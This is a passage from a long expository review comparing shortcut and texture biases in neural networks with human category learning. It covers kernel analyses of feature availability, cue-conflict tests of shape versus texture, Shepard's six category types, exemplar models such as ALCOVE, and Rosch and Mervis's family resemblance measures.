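However, reaching that combination can take a long time. Suppose both cues have a predictivity of 0.90, they correlate at 0.6 within each category, and one has twice the scale of the other. In a linear model, the larger-scale cue initially contributes four times as much as the other. Their contributions eventually become equal, but the final approach to equality is about twenty times slower than the initial fall in the error. A linear model that stops training early will therefore look biased towards the larger-scale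 cue. Unfinished training probably doesn't fully explain the bias in nonlinear networks, because Hermann and colleagues found much less bias in linear ones.

### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain the role of nonlinear units. The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so researchers can use it to predict what the network will learn.

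The kernel decomposes into patterns of output across examples, called eigenfunctions. The network learns each pattern at its own speed, and the function it ends up with is a mixture of them. For a linear network whose examples lie very close to their category averages, the kernel has only one pattern, a weighted sum of the two cues, so amplifying a cue changes the size of the output but not its form. If the units instead replace negative totals with zero, the kernel has two patterns, one of which is not a weighted sum, and amplifying a cue changes the proportions of the mixture.

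The resulting rule is simple. If *μ* is the distance of a feature's category averages from zero, the nonlinear network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂

When two features are equally predictive, the network always relies more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, the network relies more on the shortcut once it is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the core feature.

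That figure may be unreliable because the proof covers two-layer networks and replaces the true kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the two sensitivities first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure, so the proof gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It also assumes that the examples in a category hardly vary, in which case both features would be almost perfectly predictive.

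The linear half of the proof also covers less than it seems to, because its measure of sensitivity detects only whether further amplification changes the form of the output. It does not detect how unequally the single pattern weights the cues. Each cue's weight in that pattern is proportional to the square of its amplification, which gives equally predictive cues the same 4-to-1 split as in the table.

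Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also doubt the assumption of tightly packed examples, since real data scatter widely. They analyse a linear network whose examples form clusters of unequal size. The shortcut holds in the large clusters, such as waterbirds on water, and fails in the small ones. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, training with squared error gives the direction of each cluster a weight whose size is

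share × distance / (spread + share × distance²)

The share is the cluster's fraction of the examples, the distance is how far its centre is from zero, and the spread is the average variance within clusters. With a distance of 1 and a spread of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With no spread, both weights would be 1.

A linear network can depend heavily on a shortcut, but this dependence is not shortcut bias as Hermann and colleagues define it, because they subtract the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut. The formula describes the linear function with the smallest possible error, and the optimal classifier for these data also relies on the majority's features. The effect of a large cluster is closer to predictivity than to availability.

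Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs, to counter gradient starvation. Lim and colleagues show that a very strong penalty gives a linear network the same boundary between categories as training with squared error, and the majority's features still dominate that boundary. Preventing overconfidence therefore cannot remove every dependence on shortcuts.

They also propose measuring availability in real networks by calculating how closely a set of labels matches the patterns that the kernel makes fastest to learn. In pictures of digits with a patch in the corner, the patch's measured availability rose as its width grew from one pixel to seven. In Waterbirds and a collection of celebrity photographs, the shortcut labels were more available to a ResNet-18 than the correct labels. The celebrity photographs are weaker evidence because the researchers chose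 the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

### Is availability the same as salience?

The Rescorla-Wagner rule includes a term for salience, which is how noticeable a signal is. In a linear model, the square of a cue's scale is exactly equivalent to salience, because each trial changes the cue's contribution by the learning rate times the squared scale times the error. Amplifying a cue to twice its scale therefore gives it four times the salience. The earlier example of overshadowing, with rates of 0.20 and 0.05 and final strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, is the same calculation as the table above.

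The effect of salience also has the same limits in animals and models. If signals always occur together, salience permanently affects how the weight is divided among them. If they sometimes occur apart, and the final weights are unique, salience affects only how fast the animal or the model reaches those weights.

The match does not hold in nonlinear networks. Hermann and colleagues found that networks were still biased between features at the end of training even when the features were not copies of each other, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule would eventually remove any effect of salience in that case. The rule also has no counterpart to nesting, because it starts from signals that the animal can already perceive. A network has to construct a nested feature in its hidden layers, and the feature becomes easier to use as those layers improve. Availability can therefore change during training,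 while salience in the rule is constant.

Availability also depends on the kind of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used features that extend "exclusive or" to longer strings of bits. Each feature is on if an odd number of certain bits are on, and the network has to learn which bits count. Longer strings make the feature less available, and wrong labels make it less predictive. Transformers, the design behind large language models, did better than simple fully connected networks with wrong labels but worse with long strings. The comparison is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

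The amount of data also mattered. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better of two features in every combination that Paren tried. A harder test combined five short features that agreed with the label 60% of the time with a longer one that always agreed. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network learned the training set almost perfectly, but they usually failed to use the longer feature if it was ten or more bits long.

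Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation based on the shortest description of the data. A complex rule takes longer to describe but only has to be described once, while the information needed to correct a simple rule's mistakes grows with the number of examples. More data should therefore push a network from a simple shortcut towards a more complex and more accurate feature. By the same reasoning, more data can also lead a network to learn complex features that are unreliable elsewhere.

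### Texture against shape

The best-known natural case involves ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects by texture, while people classify them by shape. They tested both on cue-conflict images, in which a program that imitates artistic styles had given one object the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. The set has 1,280 images from 16 categories, and researchers leave out the 80 whose shape and texture belong to the same category.

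shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match either the shape or the texture

People's shape bias is 96%, while that of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, is only 22%. These figures appear in Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

Texture resembles an amplified feature because it covers most of the picture. The style program even spreads it over the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background, while keeping it on the object, raises the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as retraining them on pictures with altered styles. The original scores therefore depended partly on how much area the texture covered.

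Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this objection and add others. The transferred textures also carry colours and pieces of outline. Participants in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. And a network that favours one cue when two conflict may not depend on that cue in ordinary pictures.

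They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, with 3 × 3 pieces for the overall shape and 6 × 6 for the shapes of parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that preserves edges. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a fraction of accuracy on the original pictures. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions.

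| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, not on texture. But their own measurements show that the treatments differed in strength, which makes the results hard to compare and the conclusion less certain. The smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape.

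Comparing the rows is safer because people and networks saw the same pictures. Reducing texture cut the basic network's accuracy by a fifth and people's by a fiftieth, so texture still mattered more to the network. Modern training closed much of the gap without changing the network's design, and CLIP came very close to people. But some modern training methods blank out parts of pictures, which may have prepared the networks for shuffled pictures.

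ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. Fields and residential areas differ in texture, and some diagnoses depend on colour, so we would expect these results if networks favoured more predictive cues. None of these tests measures how well texture and shape each predict the labels in ImageNet, so they cannot show how much of the preference for texture comes from its availability.

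Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, that it is often hard to see what the 2018 images show. People often disagreed about which texture an image contained. When networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The shape-bias ratio hides such failures, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

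The replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images, using categories that people can recognize from either one. A basic ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The near-balance partly reflects the choice of categories, so it does not establish that the network uses the two cues equally in ordinary photographs. The test is more useful for comparing networks. Among 32 ResNet-50s, shape preference was higher after training with conflicting textures, distorted textures, or mixed and masked pictures. Training against tiny adversarial changes to the image had no clear effect, although the effect had appeared large on the old images.

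### Current vision models

Large recent models are much closer to people on the cue-conflict images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a shape bias of 0.87 for ViT-22B, a very large image classifier, and 0.99 for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 0.60.

Slightly blurring the test images raised OpenCLIP's score from 0.60 to 0.96, the same as people's, without retraining. Blur removes the fine detail that carries texture. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which has a similar effect, and OpenCLIP scored 0.91 on images reduced to that size. People in these experiments see each image for only a fifth of a second, and Wolff and colleagues calculate that human vision then filters out fine detail much as their blur does. Part of the old difference between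 people and networks may therefore come from the detail that reaches them rather than how they weight it. The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on a wider set of distorted images from 0.78 to 0.72, which matches the human figure.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide the training of image classifiers also makes them rely less on texture and more on shape. In 2024, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, and found shape biases between 53% and 74%. One model's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the wording of the question.

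*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on seven other conflicts between cues. One set of images combined the coarse detail of one object with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse detail in 79.5% of their answers, while no model did so in more than 61.0%. When a picture of an object had the name of a different object written across it, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object 29.4% of the time, but the largest chose it 96.5%.

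The four models tested almost always followed instructions to attend to the left half of a picture or to the written word, but instructions to use the foreground, the fine detail or one colour channel had much less effect. To find out why, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers to read each cue from the models' internal representations. At the best layer, the classifiers read position, objects and words with 96% to 99% accuracy, but they reached at most 86% for foreground and background, 72% for coarse and fine detail, and 49% for the colour channels. The foreground and detail cues were in the picture but hard to extract. A small set of extra inputs, trained to alter the visual representation, brought two of the models to between 87% and 99% on those cues, compared with 68% for the best instructions.

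## How people concentrate on a few cues

Training on errors gives some weight to every cue that helps reduce them. People are often more selective, and may learn one or two valid cues while missing others. Psychologists explain much of this by selective attention, which means giving some dimensions more weight than others when judging similarity. A dimension is a way in which items differ, such as size, and its values ("large" and "small") are the cues.

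### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an experiment with eight objects, one for each combination of shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). There are 70 ways to choose four of the objects as category A, but only six differ in structure, because the rest just swap one dimension or value for another.

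| Type | Members of category A | Cue validity of "square" | Cue validity of "black" | Cue validity of "large" | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | All squares | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2% |
| III | Black squares, the large white square and the small black triangle | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6.1% |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the features square, black and large | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6.5% |
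| V | All squares except the small white one, plus the small white triangle | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.5% |
| VI | Objects with one or all three of the features square, black and large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 14.3% |

Type II, for example, is the "exclusive or" problem with an irrelevant dimension added, so the learner has to combine shape with colour and can ignore size.

The original study had only six participants. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, repeated it with 120 students, 40 for each type, using solid or dotted lines instead of colours. The students classified one object at a time and saw the correct answer after each one. They stopped after 32 correct answers in a row, or after 400 trials. The last column of the table gives their average error rate over 400 trials, assuming that students who stopped early would have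 made no more mistakes. As in 1961, Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which did not differ significantly, and finally Type VI.

The cue validity of single features does not predict this order of difficulty. People made twice as many errors on Type IV as on Type II, even though each dimension in Type IV predicts the category correctly three times out of four and no single dimension in Type II predicts it better than chance. Type IV is also a small family resemblance category. The large black square is its prototype, the other three members each differ from it in one feature, and no feature belongs to all four.

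Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins suggested that people learn which dimensions matter and ignore the rest. Type I requires attention to one dimension, Type II to two, and the others to all three.

The advantage of Type II depends on the materials. According to *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014), the more general order from easiest to hardest is I, IV, III, V, II, VI. People show this order when the dimensions are "integral", meaning hard to perceive separately, like the brightness and saturation of a colour.

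### Similarity with adjustable attention

The generalized context model makes the idea of attention exact. Robert Nosofsky developed it in the 1980s from Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, set out its three steps. The first measures the distance between a new item and each exemplar:

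distance = (sum over dimensions of attention × |difference|^*r*)^(1/*r*)

With *r* = 1, differences on separate dimensions simply add up. With *r* = 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance, which suits integral dimensions better. The second step turns distance into similarity:

similarity = *e*^(−*c* × distance^*p*)

The constant *c* measures how sharply the person tells items apart, and *p* is usually 1, so that similarity falls exponentially with distance. The last step adds up the similarities and compares the totals:

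P(A | item) = summed similarity to exemplars of A / summed similarity to exemplars of all categories

Suppose a learner has stored all eight objects of Type II and gives each dimension a third of the attention. If *r* and *p* are 1 and *c* is 6, each mismatch multiplies similarity by *e*^(−2) = 0.135. The large black square matches its own exemplar and differs from the other three members of category A in one, two and three features, so its summed similarity to A is 1 + 0.135 + 0.018 + 0.002 = 1.156. It differs from two members of category B in one feature and from the other two in two features, so its summed similarity to B is 0.307. The probability of a correct answer is 1.156/(1.156 + 0.307) = 0.79.

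If the learner ignores size and divides attention between shape and colour, a mismatch in either one multiplies similarity by *e*^(−3) = 0.050. The small black square now counts as identical to the large one. The totals become 2.005 and 0.199, and the probability rises to 0.91. The same calculation for all six types gives these average probabilities of a correct answer:

| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
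|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.721 |
| Irrelevant dimensions ignored | 0.998 | 0.910 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.721 |

With equal attention, the order of difficulty in this example is I, IV, III, V, II, VI, the same as for integral dimensions. Ignoring irrelevant dimensions moves Type II up to second place, as in the classic experiment. It cannot help with Types III to VI, because all three of their dimensions are relevant. In Type IV, for instance, ignoring any one dimension would lower the probability from 0.84 to 0.73. The same exemplars can therefore produce either order, depending on whether the learner can attend to dimensions selectively.

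### Learning what to attend to

The generalized context model has no account of how people arrive at their attention weights. John Kruschke supplied one with ALCOVE, a network whose hidden units each stand for one exemplar. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes two sets of adjustable numbers. Attention strengths on the input dimensions affect how strongly an item activates each exemplar unit, through the same similarity formula as before. Association weights then connect the exemplars with the categories, and can be negative. Both change by gradient descent on the squared error. For a single category output and *r* = *p* = 1, the rules are:

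change in association weight = learning rate × error × activation of the exemplar

change in attention = −learning rate × error × *c* × sum over exemplars of (association weight × activation × difference on that dimension)

The first is the delta rule with exemplars in place of features. The second comes from calculating how the error would change if the network stretched one dimension slightly.

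Kruschke illustrates this with four items at the corners of a square. The two on the left belong to one category and the two on the right to another, so only horizontal position distinguishes the categories. Let *c* and both attention strengths be 1, let the target be +1 for the left-hand category, and suppose earlier training gave the left exemplars association weights of 0.4 and the right ones −0.4. The top-left item activates its own exemplar at 1, its two neighbours at 0.368 and the opposite corner at 0.135. The output is 0.346, so the error is 0.654.

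Both exemplars that differ from the item horizontally belong to the wrong category and lower the output. The rule raises horizontal attention by 0.132 times the learning rate, which makes those exemplars less active. Of the two exemplars that differ vertically, the nearer one belongs to the right category and has the greater effect, so vertical attention falls by 0.061 times the learning rate. Attention cannot change on the first trial if the association weights start at zero, because the network has to learn something about the exemplars before it can use the error to determine which dimension to stretch.

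ALCOVE can stretch the space only along the dimensions of its input, so it has difficulty with categories separated by a diagonal line. Kruschke regards this limit as a strength, because people also tend to take longer over such categories.

Nosofsky and colleagues compared ALCOVE with several other models, including Gluck and Bower's configural-cue network, on the learning curves from their 1994 experiment. The configural-cue network has 26 inputs for the eight objects: 6 single features, 12 pairs and 8 triples.

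| Model | Variation in error rates explained | Prediction for Type II |
|---|---|---|
| ALCOVE | 95.5% | Clearly easier than III, IV and V |
| ALCOVE without attention learning | 85.3% | Harder than III and IV |
| Configural-cue network | 87.5% | Harder than III |
| Configural-cue network with attention to dimensions | 84.5% | Slightly easier than III |

The percentages for the last three models are close, so the third column is more informative. The configural-cue network learns faster when more cues are valid. It does better on Type III than on Type II because three pairs of features always indicate category A in Type III (black square, large square and small black), and only two do in Type II. People benefit more from having both Type II pairs involve the same two dimensions.

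Adding attention to the configural-cue network did not solve the problem. In the extended version, all cues from the same dimension, or the same combination of dimensions, share a learning rate that rises when they prove useful. The network learned the pairs as intended, but on Type III it also gave fairly large weights to "square" and "black", which are each right 75% of the time. It used every kind of evidence at once and learned Type III almost as fast as Type II. Nosofsky and colleagues suggest that people attend to a more limited set of cues, and that the model needs a limit on its capacity. ALCOVE had no such explicit limit, but it applied attention to whole dimensions and had no separate weights for partly valid features.

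### Ordinary networks and the one-dimension advantage

ALCOVE has attention built in, so its success does not show whether an ordinary network would develop the same preference. Kruschke examined this in *Human Category Learning* (1993) and found that networks trained with standard backpropagation (gradient descent through hidden layers) did not attend selectively to dimensions as people do.

One test used eight rectangles that differed in height and in the position of a line inside them. One dimension was enough to separate the categories in the "filtration" task, but the "condensation" task required both because the boundary ran diagonally. People learned filtration faster, whereas a network with one hidden layer learned both tasks at the same rate. The network's hidden units can take any weighted sum of the inputs, so a diagonal boundary need not be harder for it than one that follows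 a dimension.

Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, repeated the test with a deeper network. They first confirmed the old result with a network of eight hidden units. When they added a second hidden layer of three units, the network learned filtration faster than condensation without an attention mechanism. They propose that successive layers build more selective features.

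The experiment doesn't isolate depth, however, because the added layer was also a bottleneck, with all the information passing through three units. A control with eight units in both layers would have separated the effect of depth from that of the bottleneck. The deeper network also took 2,000 training trials to learn, compared with 50 for the shallow one.

Hanson and colleagues then used 20 computer-generated faces, each a random variation on one of two prototypes. With 50 × 50 pixel images as input, even the network with one hidden layer learned the filtration version faster. But the categories in that version were the two families of faces, while the condensation version mixed members of both families in each category. Any learner that relies on overall resemblance would find the families easier to separate. The result shows that a network trained on complex stimuli can reproduce the human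 difference in speed, but it is weak evidence that the network attended to fewer dimensions.

### Sorting without feedback

In all these experiments a teacher decided what the categories were, but in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson, 1987) people made their own. If family resemblance is a natural principle for forming categories, people should group items around prototypes without being told to.

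The basic set had ten cartoon animals that varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Two were prototypes with opposite values on every dimension (coded 1111 and 0000). Each of the other eight differed from one prototype in a single feature. Participants had to sort the animals into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural.

Grouping the animals around the prototypes produces the greater overall similarity. With this grouping, an animal shares on average 9.6 features with the other members of its group and 6.4 with the members of the other group, a difference of 3.2. Sorting by one dimension, such as number of legs, reduces the difference to 2.0. But every participant in the first experiment sorted by one dimension.

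Several changes to the task failed to stop most people from sorting by one dimension. With six dimensions instead of four, 19 of 20 people still did so. Telling people to use all the properties had no effect. Neither did telling them that the animals formed two genetically related groups and asking them to consider how each property might be an adaptation, even when labels identified the prototypes as the "best adapted" animals. In that experiment, 49 of 50 people used one dimension, although many of them went on to discuss the adaptive value of the others.

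Another version gave each dimension three values, so that no dimension divided the animals neatly in two. Fourteen of 41 people still sorted by a single dimension, some by looking for tiny differences between tails of medium length. Eight produced the family resemblance grouping, but only one described a strategy that matched it. Most of the other seven had begun with one dimension and used a second to place the remaining animals, which happened to give the same groups.

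People sorted differently when they had knowledge that connected the features. In one experiment, each imaginary patient had five symptoms. Two pairs of symptoms were perfectly correlated, but only one pair, such as earache and dizziness, had an obvious causal link. Of 38 people, 21 sorted by the causally linked pair, 7 by the other pair and 4 by the remaining single symptom. Some explained that an ear infection could cause both symptoms.

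People finally formed family resemblance groups when a theme linked the features of the items. When the items were descriptions of women with traits related to introversion or extroversion, 10 of 14 people grouped them around the prototypes if the wording of the traits varied between descriptions. With identical wording, only 3 of 12 did, but 8 of 13 did when the experimenters mentioned that five of the women were extroverts and five introverts. In the last experiment, 24 people were told that half of a set of animals could fly. Nine combined features such as small bodies, feathers and webbed feet, but 14 still sorted by one dimension.

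Medin and colleagues conclude that a deeper principle may underlie a family resemblance among surface features. Birds have wings, feathers and hollow bones because these help them fly, and people who know this have a reason to group animals that have most of these features. On this view, family resemblance describes many existing categories but doesn't explain how people formed them. Rosch and Mervis's finding that family resemblance correlates with typicality still stands, because they studied categories people already had.

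The experiments do not rule out sorting by overall similarity in other circumstances, since participants saw all the items together and had time to analyse them. Medin and colleagues mention work by Deborah Kemler Nelson in which adults who had learned categories less analytically preferred to classify new items by overall similarity, and five-year-olds found categories based on overall similarity easier than those defined by one feature. Medin and colleagues also point out that people usually meet examples of a category one at a time, and each example may remind them of similar ones.

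### Features that people fail to learn

One-dimensional sorting could be just a convenient choice, since the instructions allowed any grouping. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, gave people a task with correct answers and rewarded them for accuracy. Each image was a figure built from small coloured patches, arranged in five straight segments. There were five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Two features identified the category. One was the figure's shape, meaning the arrangement of its segments, and the other differed between experiments:

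- a patch of a particular colour in a particular place
- the colour of one segment
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw 300 training images for one second each. Test images then showed which feature the participants had learned. Some of these images had both features, some had only one, and some combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another.

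In the experiments with patch location, segment colour and patch size, people relied on shape. When only the other feature remained, their average accuracy was between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing. A ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ordinary photographs learned something about shape but relied more on the other feature.

The researchers then removed the shape from a fifth of the training images by scattering the segments, but kept the second feature in all of them. The network came to rely almost entirely on the second feature. People still used shape, and scored between 18% and 24% without it.

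Malhotra and colleagues describe the second feature as more predictive than shape in this condition, but the difference was in category validity. A shape still identified its category perfectly whenever it was present, so its cue validity remained 1, while its category validity fell to 0.8. Someone who used only shape could classify 80% of the training images correctly and guess a fifth of the rest correctly, for 84% overall. People relied on shape and ignored the second feature, which would have helped them.

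Overall colour was the exception. When both features were always present, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was sometimes missing, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. People could therefore respond to how often a feature was useful, but they rarely learned both features, as an ideal statistical learner would have done.

A further experiment removed shape, with ten people for each remaining feature and 500 training trials. Accuracy on new images was 98.7% for overall colour and 52.4% for patch size, but 21.5% for segment colour and 17.5% for patch location. Competition from shape therefore cannot explain these failures. Poor eyesight cannot explain them either, since participants in a pilot study could point accurately to a single patch. In a last experiment the researchers told people which feature to use, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and raised the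 reward. People's results hardly changed, whereas the network learned all four features.

Malhotra and colleagues think limited memory may be the reason. To discover which segment matters, a person may have to remember five colours from each image and compare them across many images. But the network also had more training. It went through its 2,000 images repeatedly until it stopped improving, while people saw a few hundred. The researchers accept that some people might switch to a more predictive feature such as patch size after much more practice.

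### Whether training can supply the missing bias

Some researchers attribute such differences to experience. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks prefer texture because of the photographs they are trained on, and that networks can learn to prefer shape from altered photographs. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reached a similar conclusion in 2020. Adults, likewise, have spent their lives in a world where shape is a good guide to what an object is.

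Malhotra and colleagues tested this reply by starting with a ResNet-50 trained on Geirhos's altered photographs. It used shape more than the ordinary network did, but it still relied more on the second feature when shape was sometimes missing. It did so even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last.

However, their test does not rule out the explanation from experience. The frozen layers may still represent colours and patches, and the new last layer can give them large weights. The network had learned to represent images and to rely on certain features for the old categories, but it had never learned which kinds of feature to try first in a new task. Children may learn this. Malhotra and colleagues cite evidence that intensive teaching of new categories can create a shape bias in very young children.

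Meta-learning trains a network on thousands of small learning tasks instead of one large one. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether a network trained on realistic tasks has difficulty with the same kinds of categories as people. They had the language model Claude 2 generate about 10,000 category problems for each of three feature counts. One problem was to tell healthy from unhealthy foods by their sodium, fat and protein. They then trained a small transformer to predict each item's category from the earlier items and their categories. After training, its weights were fixed, and it learned new categories only from the examples in its input.

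On Shepard's six types, this network made the fewest errors on Type I and the most on Type VI. Its learning curves were much closer to people's (mean squared error 0.03) than those of a similar network trained on artificial problems with straight boundaries (0.26). Type II was as hard as Type VI for the second network.

This agrees only partly with the human order. Jagadish and colleagues describe the curves for Types II to V as clustered together, whereas people characteristically find Type II easier than Types III to V. The network also stopped improving after 64 trials, while people went on learning for much longer. A network trained only on straight boundaries would be expected to do poorly on "exclusive or", so a better control is a third network, trained on artificial problems with curved boundaries. In a comparison of eight models on people's individual choices in Types I to IV, the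 network trained on realistic problems did best, ahead of both other networks and the generalized context model.

A learner used to the realistic problems would have some reason to look for a few good cues. The researchers measured how unevenly the features in each problem contributed to the answer, using the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few features contribute most of the answer. It averaged 0.45 for 28 real data sets, 0.38 for the problems from the language model and 0.32 for the artificial ones with straight boundaries. However, the realistic problems also had noisier categories and more correlated features, so the comparison does not show which property made the network more like people.

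In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues extended the method to 15 experiments, including some on decisions and on predicting one quantity from another. This makes it less likely that the method works only for categories. The paper's results for the six types are not an independent confirmation, because they use the same human data and the same setting for random variation in responses.

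A preference for simple rules would also produce the human order of difficulty. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) uses meta-learning to transfer such a preference from Rational Rules, a model that favours short logical descriptions, to a neural network. With a typical setting, Rational Rules has error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% on Types I to VI. A network that matched the human order exactly would therefore not establish that people's selectivity comes from the statistics of everyday tasks.

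## Family resemblance and typicality in networks

People seldom sort new items by family resemblance, but the categories they already have show it strongly. Rosch and Mervis measured it by counting the features that members of a category share, and their counts closely matched people's judgments of typicality. A simple neural network that learns which features things have computes almost the same measure. Tests on image classifiers and language models have given more mixed results.

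### Counting shared features

Rosch and Mervis picked 20 items in each of six categories, from clear cases to doubtful ones. Furniture items ranged from chair and sofa to vase and telephone. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its features. Each student described one item from every category, so each item had 20 descriptions. Two judges removed features that were plainly false. If a feature listed for one item was obviously true of another, the judges added it to the second item's list.

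A feature's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its features. If 14 vehicles had wheels and one had a sail, wheels would add 14 points to a vehicle's score and a sail would add 1.

Other people had already rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The table compares the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

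| Category | Correlation of family resemblance with typicality | Features shared by the five most typical items | Features shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

The correlations were almost the same (0.84 to 0.93) when the researchers used the logarithms of the weights, so the result does not depend on the exact scale.

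In four of the six categories, only one feature belonged to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. The shared feature was often useless for identifying the category, such as "you eat it" for fruit. The last two columns suggest why people still feel that a definition must exist. Someone who hears "vehicle" probably thinks of cars and trucks, and the five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common.

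Judgments of overall similarity gave the same result. Fifteen people rated the similarity of every pair of items within five of the categories, and a computer program placed similar items close together in a space. Items with higher family resemblance scores fell nearer the centre, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. This is useful for studying networks because they also represent items as points in a space, where researchers can measure distances without naming any features.

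Members of a category that share more features with other categories tend to be rated less typical. Students rated pictures of chairs and cars for typicality, and others listed the features they saw. Chairs that had more in common with sofas, stools and cushions tended to get lower ratings (a correlation of −0.67), as did cars that had more in common with trucks, buses and motorcycles (−0.86).

Rosch and Mervis summarize both effects by saying that typicality depends on the cue validity of an item's features. Their family resemblance score is closer to category validity. If the 20 items are equally common, a feature's weight divided by 20 is P(feature | category). A feature found in one bird and in no other animal has perfect cue validity, but it adds only one point to that bird's score. The comparison with other categories reflects cue validity.

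These are correlations, and students may have listed more of the shared features for items they already considered typical. The researchers therefore made up categories of letter strings so that they could control the overlap. One category contained JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string scrambled. Their family resemblance scores are 15, 19, 21, 21, 19 and 15. While learning to tell this category from another, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the two middle strings and 5.5 on the two end ones. After practice they classified the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the end ones in 692, and they judged the middle strings more typical. These differences were absent in a control category where every string had the same score.

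The control strings also allowed a separate test of overlap with another category. When the contrasting category used some of the same letters, students made 7.1 errors on the strings that shared the fewest letters with it and gave them a typicality score of 5.3. For the strings that shared the most letters, they made 12.6 errors and gave a score of 1.8. Either kind of overlap can therefore produce differences in typicality by itself.

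### A network that learns which features things have

Rosch and Mervis describe how categories are structured, but not how a learner comes to reflect that structure. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out an answer for a network simple enough to solve exactly.

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its features, such as "can fly". In the simplest case there is one input unit for each item and one output unit for each feature, with a hidden layer between them. The training data do not include the fact that a canary is a bird. An image classifier works in the opposite direction, from appearance to label.

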